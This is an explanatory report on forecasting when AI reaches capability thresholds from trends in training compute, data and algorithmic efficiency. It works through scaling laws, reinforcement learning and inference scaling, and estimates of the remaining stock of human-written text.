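# Forecasting planetary-scale AI capability from trends in compute, data and algorithms

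## What is being forecast, and the chain of inference behind it

Forecasting AI capability from input trends means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability by extrapolating past growth in three inputs: the computation used for training, the amount of training data, and the efficiency of the algorithms. All three have grown exponentially in recent years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It estimates that each year the computation behind the largest models grows by a factor of about 5, training datasets by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by between 2 and 6.

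Prediction markets and models built on computing trends now place their central estimates for human-level AI in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human authors checked and revised it. Whether such dates follow from the trends depends on several further steps, each of which uses terms that need defining.

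### What a model does, and what goes into it

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. The examples are split into tokens, small units of data such as part of a word or a patch of an image.

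A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. After "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make a cup of", it might assign 80% to "tea", 12% to "coffee" and the remaining 8% to other tokens. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.22 if that token was "tea" and 2.1 if it was "coffee". The average penalty over a large body of text is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

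Loss cannot reach zero on real text, because the same words can be followed by different continuations, and no one knows how low it can go. Mint's *Explained*, a newspaper account of a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, lists this unknown floor among the drawbacks he sees in using loss to measure progress.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict tokens in a vast body of data. Bengio and colleagues write that this takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A multimodal model is trained on more than one kind of data, such as text together with images, video, audio or sensor readings. Developers usually add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model earns a reward for good answers or completed tasks. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when it runs, including to write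 out intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that earlier capability gains came largely from bigger models and longer pretraining, but that since January 2025 a growing share has come from training after pretraining and from inference compute.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

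Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 but which scores higher on a range of tests. Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms into one number, effective compute, by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient in the past year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, with last year as the reference.

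### Two meanings of "planetary-scale"

"Planetary-scale capability" has no accepted definition, and the phrase allows two readings. One defines it by its consequences, as any ability of an AI system whose use would change conditions worldwide, such as doing most office work or finding exploitable flaws in the software behind power grids and banks.

The other reading concerns what the system observes. The World Economic Forum's *What is planetary intelligence*, an opinion article linked to the Forum's 2026 annual meeting, uses "planetary intelligence" to mean large AI models joined to a network of satellites that carry both sensors and processors. Such a model would calculate how crops in the American Midwest or shipping in the Strait of Hormuz should look at a given moment, compare the result with new satellite images, and flag any mismatch. Planet, a company that photographs the whole Earth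 daily, already holds around 3,500 images of each place on land.

Observing the whole planet and having worldwide effects are separate properties of an AI system. A text-only model could disrupt labour markets on every continent, while one that monitors every field and harbour might only improve crop statistics. Forecasts from compute, data and algorithms are mostly about effects, so this report uses "planetary-scale capability" to mean an ability whose use would change conditions worldwide. Satellite imagery is still relevant, though more narrowly, because experiments with it test whether models improve with scale on data other than text.

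### The thresholds that stand in for it

A change in conditions worldwide is too vague an event to date. Forecasters therefore choose a capability threshold, a stated level of performance, and try to date its arrival. Four thresholds come up again and again:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in the usage of Sarma and colleagues, a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks.
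- Transformative AI is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or into the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.
- An automated coder is a system that could take over all the programming work at a leading AI company, leaving its human programmers with nothing to write.
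- Superintelligence, for Genewein and colleagues, is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

These thresholds require very different levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues illustrate superintelligence by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. An automated coder would be far less capable and might change little outside the software industry. It interests forecasters because AI companies would use it to build better AI, which could bring the other thresholds closer. Automating all or nearly all AI research and development is a related but more demanding threshold.

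Small differences in wording also change what is being forecast. Many expert surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence". Sarma and colleagues describe it in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The second standard is lower, so a forecaster could reasonably give it an earlier date.

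Unlike the other three, transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasts often treat as one: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; organisations use it widely; and its effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets or security. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software can spread much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so AI may not have the same lag. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. Planetary-scale capability, as defined above, is reached when the ability first exists, though the worldwide change would come with its use, possibly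 much later.

### Five links from inputs to a date

Genewein and colleagues split the forecasting problem into two questions: how much compute will be available at a given time, and how it will translate into capabilities. They consider the first question more tractable. The full chain of inference that leads to a date has five links.

1. Inputs grow at a known rate. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Anyone who extends this rate assumes that money, chips, electricity, data and research ideas will keep arriving as they have until now.

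2. Inputs lower loss by a known formula. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, record the loss of each, and fit a curve through the results. The forecast then assumes that the curve still holds for training runs larger than any in the series.

3. Lower loss brings capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post in which Pachocki made his proposal, traces a sequence in the company's own models: as loss fell, they became able to write coherent paragraphs, then to hold a fluent conversation, then to reason productively in steps. Pachocki adds that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecast needs the assumption that better prediction will go on turning into useful skill, and with enough regularity to plan around.

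4. A threshold corresponds to some level of inputs. To turn "AGI" into a quantity of compute, a forecaster needs an anchor, and some of the models that produce dates take theirs from estimates of the computation that a human brain performs. This assumes that a system with enough compute and data will cross the threshold, with no missing ingredient that more of the same inputs cannot supply. Sarma and colleagues hesitate at this point, because in their view the level of inputs does not uniquely determine capability.

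5. Therefore a date. The forecaster looks up when the growing inputs will reach the required level. The assumption is that the other four links all hold at once and over the same span of years, so that the growth rate, the loss formula and the anchor describe the same future systems.

### Scaling laws and trends over time

The chain combines two kinds of regularity that are easy to confuse, since both appear as smooth lines on a chart. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or another score, to model size, data and compute. In a simple form it reads

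L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, E is the floor below which loss cannot fall, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The calendar does not enter into it. If α were 0.1, ten times the compute would close about a fifth of the gap between the current loss and the floor, whether developers took six months or twenty years to assemble that compute.

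A trend over time relates an input to the calendar. If compute stands at C₀ today and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at

C = C₀ × g^t

and this formula is silent about what the compute achieves. Putting it into the scaling law gives a forecast of loss by year. For the date of a threshold, the forecaster also needs C*, the compute at which a system would cross it. The waiting time is then

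t = log(C* / C₀) / log(g)

so two numbers settle the date: how many times more compute the threshold requires, and how fast compute grows. The table works this out for three invented requirements. The tenfold column uses the rate of effective compute that Genewein and colleagues adopt. The fourfold column uses the growth they report for compute in the largest training runs, as though algorithms stopped improving today.

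| Compute required, relative to today | Years at tenfold yearly growth | Years at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 3 | 5 |
| 100,000 times | 5 | 8.3 |
| 10 million times | 7 | 11.6 |

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of C*, so large errors in C* cause only modest errors in the date as long as compute keeps growing. At tenfold annual growth, a forecaster who underestimates C* by a factor of 100 is only two years early. If growth stalls before compute reaches the true C*, the same error can make the forecast early by an indefinite number of years. A forecast therefore needs both the scaling law and the trend in compute growth. Laboratory experiments could measure the scaling law very precisely without settling the date, because they provide no information about future budgets. Even a perfect record of compute growth would not give a date without a value for C*.

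Some forecasters plot capability directly against time. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many tests into a single score per model. Extending either trend to a threshold requires no scaling law and no estimate of C*. The forecast still depends on the inputs, though less visibly, because the trend rose while developers were multiplying their compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies may cut their spending sharply if it fails to earn revenue. Compute would then grow much more slowly, and progress would have to come more from better algorithms.

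## Controlled experiments on what more compute buys

The step from inputs to loss is the only one between a computing budget and a forecast date that researchers can test in a laboratory. They choose a network design, a body of text and a training procedure, then train many small models, changing one quantity at a time. One series might vary only the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), another only the number of training tokens. The researchers measure every model's loss on text held back from training, plot the losses on logarithmic axes and fit a curve. Then they train a much larger model and check whether its loss falls on the curve. Few of these larger runs are done because they are expensive.

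Training compute follows from the other two quantities. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. A model with N parameters that reads D tokens therefore uses about

C = 6 × N × D

FLOP. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to 5.9 × 10^23.

### How to split a budget between size and data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few per cent when they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and kept the number of parameters fixed.

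Loss depended strongly on scale and fell in a regular pattern as scale increased. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute, with a well-chosen model size, cut it by about 11%. These relations held over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in model size and two in data. The fitted formulas have no floor, so taken literally, they imply that loss would approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from these trends at the largest scales they tested, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

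They advised spending a growing budget mostly on size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. This seems odd given their own exponents, since loss fell slightly faster with extra data than with extra parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advice to sample efficiency, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Developers also favored size. By early 2022 the largest models had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

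Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In the most transparent of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked the capacity to fit the data well and larger ones were trained on too little text. As the budget rose, the best size and the best amount of text grew at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute called for about 3.2 times as much of each. The other two methods gave roughly the same result.

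Under the exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute requires about 6.5 times as much text, compared with about 32 times as much if model size and data grow in equal proportion. With equal growth, the same trend in compute therefore reaches the limits of the text supply far sooner.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement to two features of the earlier design. Training software makes large adjustments to the network at first and small ones towards the end, on a schedule that should match the planned length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model, and for shorter runs they used the loss partway through it. The network had not yet had its final small adjustments at that point, so its loss was higher than if the run had been planned to end there, which distorted the comparison between model size and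 data. Many of the earlier models were also much smaller, with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the DeepMind models had more than 500 million, and the relation between compute and best model size bends slightly over that range.

To test their answer, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. That budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine in their experiments. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

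This was an unusually ambitious test of a scaling law, but Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two large runs and none at intermediate scales. Besides its different split between size and text, Chinchilla had a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) and a slightly different mix of data. They also found that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute budgets, which suggests that their formula may still recommend models that are too large.

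### The loss formula, worked through

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, while L and E are the loss and its floor, as before. A / N^α is the penalty for a network of limited size, which shrinks as the network grows. B / D^β is the penalty for having learned from a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink, and A and B set how large they are to begin with.

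The best split of a budget follows from the formula. With 6 × N × D fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to give up about 1% of the text. At the optimum the gain from the first change exactly cancels the loss from the second, which happens when

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this derivation to explain the rule of thumb that the ratio of training tokens to parameters should stay fixed. In experiments, α and β are close to each other, and when they are equal, the best ratio is the same at every budget. For Chinchilla, it was 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is lower for a smaller model.

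The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty works out at 0.083 and the data penalty at 0.163, which gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

If a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase equally between model size and data, the model has about 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss to 1.86. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5. The next tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 0.05 and the one after that by less than 0.04, because each removes about 29% of the remaining gap to the floor. The formula does not show whether such small reductions in loss produce useful skill.

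The constants were also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their best fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Two mistakes explained the difference. The original paper had rounded its exponents, and at typical data sizes rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13%. More seriously, the fitting software had stopped before it found the best values, because the DeepMind team had averaged the errors of the runs instead of adding them up. The DeepMind researchers confirmed this.

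The original fit had shown signs of error. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but the team had fewer than 500. Its published constants also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the same team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, so the advice on how to split a budget still holds. The forecast of loss changed more, as the table shows for budgets split equally between model size and data.

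| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss with the refit of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |
| Unlimited | | | 1.69 | 1.82 |

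At Chinchilla's scale, the losses predicted by the two fits differ by about 0.03, which hardly matters. At a thousand times the compute, the original constants predict a loss of 1.78, which is impossible under the refit because its floor is 1.82. The fits also disagree on how much the loss could still fall after Chinchilla (0.25 under the original constants, 0.16 under the refit), although both describe the same few hundred experiments. The floor is the hardest constant to estimate because no run comes near it, and it matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates.

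*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula forecasts. The formula described the original dataset well when fitted to all of it, but did worse when fitted only to the runs that used less compute and then used to predict those that used more. The errors grew with the gap in compute. A close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger.

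### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. The model writes several attempts at a problem, software checks the answers, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. Researchers track the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten.

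Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* as the first large systematic study of its kind. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). By comparison, they report, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips for the reinforcement learning of its model R1-Zero, which was 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

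The results followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^s)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems. More compute in these experiments meant going through the same problems again.

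The curve predicted well over the range the team tested. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, continued the run to 100,000, and found the later scores close to the prediction. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. These extrapolations were by factors of two to three, compared with about 190 in the Chinchilla test.

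The ceiling depended heavily on the recipe. In one comparison, fixing a small numerical mismatch by storing the numbers in the network's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Many other popular refinements changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more, so a short trial could easily pick the wrong one.

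Forecasters can overestimate future gains by extending the steep middle of the curve past the recipe's ceiling, or underestimate them by treating that ceiling as the limit of reinforcement learning in general, when the next recipe may have a higher one. Khatri and colleagues measured success mainly on problems of the same kind as those in training. They also saw scores rise on a separate mathematics competition, but left open how far the gains carry over to other tasks.

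*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) casts some doubt on whether anyone can predict the ceiling before reaching it. The paper compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly. Their predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. The paper also reports that the plateau usually appears only at compute budgets that most training runs never reach.

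An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of curve. Suppose a model's pass rate follows an S-curve that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 61% and makes half its gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours, with s equal to 1. Between 5,000 and 20,000 hours the pass rate climbs from 34% to 47%, and a log-linear line fits it almost exactly, so a researcher with only those measurements could not tell whether the S-curve or the line was right. At 40,000 hours the S-curve gives 53% and the line 54%, but at 2 million hours the S-curve gives 61% and the line 93%.

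Two other papers support the log-linear description within the ranges they cover. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a fixed increment to the score. Models with lower pretraining loss also scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a correlation between −0.93 and −0.99 that strengthened as reinforcement learning compute increased. If that holds for larger models, progress in pretraining still matters even when a long reinforcement learning stage follows. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which looked outside language models, predictability depended partly on the choice of score. The agents' average reward did not improve smoothly enough to extrapolate, but when the researchers converted performance into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, these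 rose log-linearly and allowed reliable predictions up to a hundred times the compute.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that developers will soon find this route too expensive. He bases this on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In one chart, about a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the model's score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

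Later models gave him some confirmation. OpenAI's training curve for o1 and its successor o3 climbs from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores using a third of the tokens, as expected from the ratio of slopes.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates put the equivalent in inference compute at about 1,000 times, and doubling the orders of magnitude gives 1,000,000 times for reinforcement learning. Scaling up reinforcement learning has so far added little to total training compute because it started from a tiny share. If it goes from 1% to 10% of the compute used for pretraining, the total rises by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, as a July 2025 chart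 from the company xAI suggested they were for its model Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In the first version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected one more tenfold increase before further scaling would greatly raise the total. The later version allows for a factor of 10 or 100.

The critics mostly accept that reinforcement learning works largely by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, but they dispute the numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the slopes come from a handful of points on charts without absolute figures and depend on the algorithm. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had a slope more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common method, though at much smaller compute budgets than those of o1 and o3. Epoch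 AI also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was such a small part of the cost.

In the forum discussion under *How well does RL scale*, one reader also objected that slopes don't capture the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which extra inference compute stops helping. The reader doubted that an early version of Grok 4 could match the finished one if given a hundred times longer to think. Ord replied that he did not deny the effect, but that users still have to pay for the longer reasoning every time they want the benefit.

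Ord had also linked the poor scaling to reinforcement learning yielding less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction. A reader pointed out that a constant handicap shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. To flatten the slope, the handicap has to grow during training, and the reader suggested that lengthening answers could be one reason it does. Ord agreed and pointed to DeepSeek's training of R1, in which the average answer grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. When answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, though developers might avoid some of this effect by controlling answer length.

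The same reader guessed that matching the effect of a given increase in pretraining compute would take an increase in reinforcement learning compute equal to that factor raised to the power of 1.5 or 2, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. For the hundredfold step between GPT generations, the reader's guess means 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, while Ord's figures mean 1,000,000 times more. These estimates are too far apart to support forecasting a date. Ord's argument about budgets is more secure. A developer can increase a small item in the budget many times over without much effect on the total, but only until that item becomes large. A forecast that extends the reinforcement learning gains of 2024 and 2025 therefore has to assume that total budgets will grow, or training recipes will improve, fast enough to compensate.

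### Longer reasoning and what it costs

Inference compute is easier to study because researchers can keep the trained model fixed and change only how long it reasons. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple method. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, which makes the model answer. To lengthen it, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model usually continues and may catch a mistake. With this method, the 32-billion-parameter model s1-32B scored higher when it reasoned for longer.

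Accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, then levels off. Ord finds that a hundredfold increase in compute often takes a model from 20% to 80% on AIME and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, though some combinations of model and test level off earlier. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots accuracy against operations per question for 19 open models and shows a similar rise and plateau. The plateau came below 10^16 FLOP per question on easier mathematics tests, and at much higher compute on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. This is weaker evidence than an experiment on a single model, because each point on the chart is a different model and differences in size and training also affect the comparison.

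Beyond some length, more reasoning can lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. With 500 tokens, the models answered 28% and 25% of the problems correctly. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. This peak is specific to those two models. Khatri and colleagues got higher final scores when they trained with 32,000 tokens per attempt, so training seems able to move the point at which extra reasoning stops helping.

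Harder problems also need disproportionately more compute. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of what frontier models can solve without writing out their reasoning, compared the time a problem takes a skilled person with the number of reasoning tokens it takes a model. Problems that took people ten times as long took models about fifteen times as many tokens. If the relation extends to much longer tasks, a thousandfold increase in time horizon would multiply the tokens per task by more than 3,000.

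A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all users, but every question adds an inference cost. Ord's example is an early reasoning model from Anthropic that got most of its improvement from reasoning for about 30 times longer. In the forum discussion, one participant argued that longer reasoning lets models do longer tasks, for which customers will pay more. Ord replied that many subscribers pay around a dollar a day for AI, and very few could pay a thousand dollars for answers that needed a thousand times the compute.

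Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and another needed 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by about a factor of three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs overall fall by very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the top of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind this trend, which tend to be more brittle in other uses.

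High inference costs can widen the gap between when a capability first appears and when it is widely used. Inference scaling experiments can inform forecasts of both, but only for tasks whose answers software can check.

### When the recipe or the data changes

Each curve so far is specific to the training recipe that produced it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that different experimental conditions can give different slopes, so it treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

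Some scaling results hold across datasets and model types. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their experiment on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on computer code, and both times found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. Their scaling exponents were close to those of ordinary language models, but for a given compute budget they needed 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a correspondingly smaller network.

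The constants are less stable than the exponents. For Gopher's compute budget, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports an optimum of 40 billion parameters on DeepMind's own web text and 73 billion on C4. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because the lower figure comes from constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. They also cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, in which better text shifted the optimum towards larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. A developer who changes the data therefore has to rerun the small experiments, which a forecaster cannot do for data that no one has collected yet. Moving beyond text makes this problem worse.

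Like any scaling law, this one can't predict a date without an assumption about how fast compute grows. Reducing the loss from 1.94 to 1.86 takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold every year and about 40 months if it doubles every year.

New training recipes can bring a given level of capability sooner without any growth in compute. In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted the best model's score on MMLU, and their average forecast for June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022, fifteen months early, with the same training compute as Gopher.

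## Data supply and scaling experiments beyond text

Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute calls for ten times as much data. Forecasts that extend compute growth into the 2030s therefore assume that developers will find enough data. The supply of public text written by people is limited, but developers can supplement it by training on the same text repeatedly, generating more with models, or using video and images, including satellite pictures. Images support such a forecast only if models improve as predictably with image data as they do with text, and if the capabilities they gain count towards the threshold being forecast.

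### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compare the amount of public human text with the amount that developers train on. Their revision of June 2024 starts from Google's index, which they put at 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying these central values gives

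250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's simulation, which lets each factor vary, gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2.1 quadrillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, which could be between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion.

As a check, they also estimated the stock from the number of people online. They estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Scaling this by the number of users in each year and adding up the years gives 3.1 quadrillion tokens. That total is an upper bound because it includes posts and pages that search engines don't index.

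Filtering experiments suggest that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth training on. But developers can train on the same text more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by 3 to 5. These two corrections nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues looked at about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Growing from 10 to 400 trillion at that rate takes

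log(40) / log(2.4) ≈ 4.2 years

which leads to 2028. The full model gives equal weight to a second projection, in which limits on compute slow the growth of datasets after about 2030. Its median year is also 2028, and its range runs from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

Large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date when it runs out only slightly, as with errors in the compute that a threshold requires. Private messages and closed social media platforms might bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the date by only about a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use most of this text, because it raises privacy problems, is lower in quality and is split among many companies. Paying people to write is no better an option, because ten million people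 typing for eight hours a day would produce only 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

The date when text runs out depends more on how developers train. To save on running costs, many developers train smaller models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. If the largest models used five times that ratio, the text would run out about a year earlier, at roughly an eighth of the compute. In an assessment from about mid-2024 of whether training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI adds that sparse models could use up the text with at most a tenth of the compute. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the same compute budget covers more tokens.

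Progress can continue after these dates, which mark when a single training run would use all the text. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to have found other data by then. A developer without new text can still train a larger model on the old text, though each additional FLOP then lowers the loss by less.

### Repeating text and generating more of it

The allowance for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023), which fitted a scaling law for models trained on the same data several times. The law converts repeated data into an effective dataset size, the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in one pass. Villalobos and colleagues report that, under this law, repetition can raise the effective size by at most 3 to 15 times. Each pass adds less than the last, so a gain of 15 would take a very wasteful number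 of passes. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at 5 because typical training runs make between one and four passes. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold gain covers less than two years of growth.

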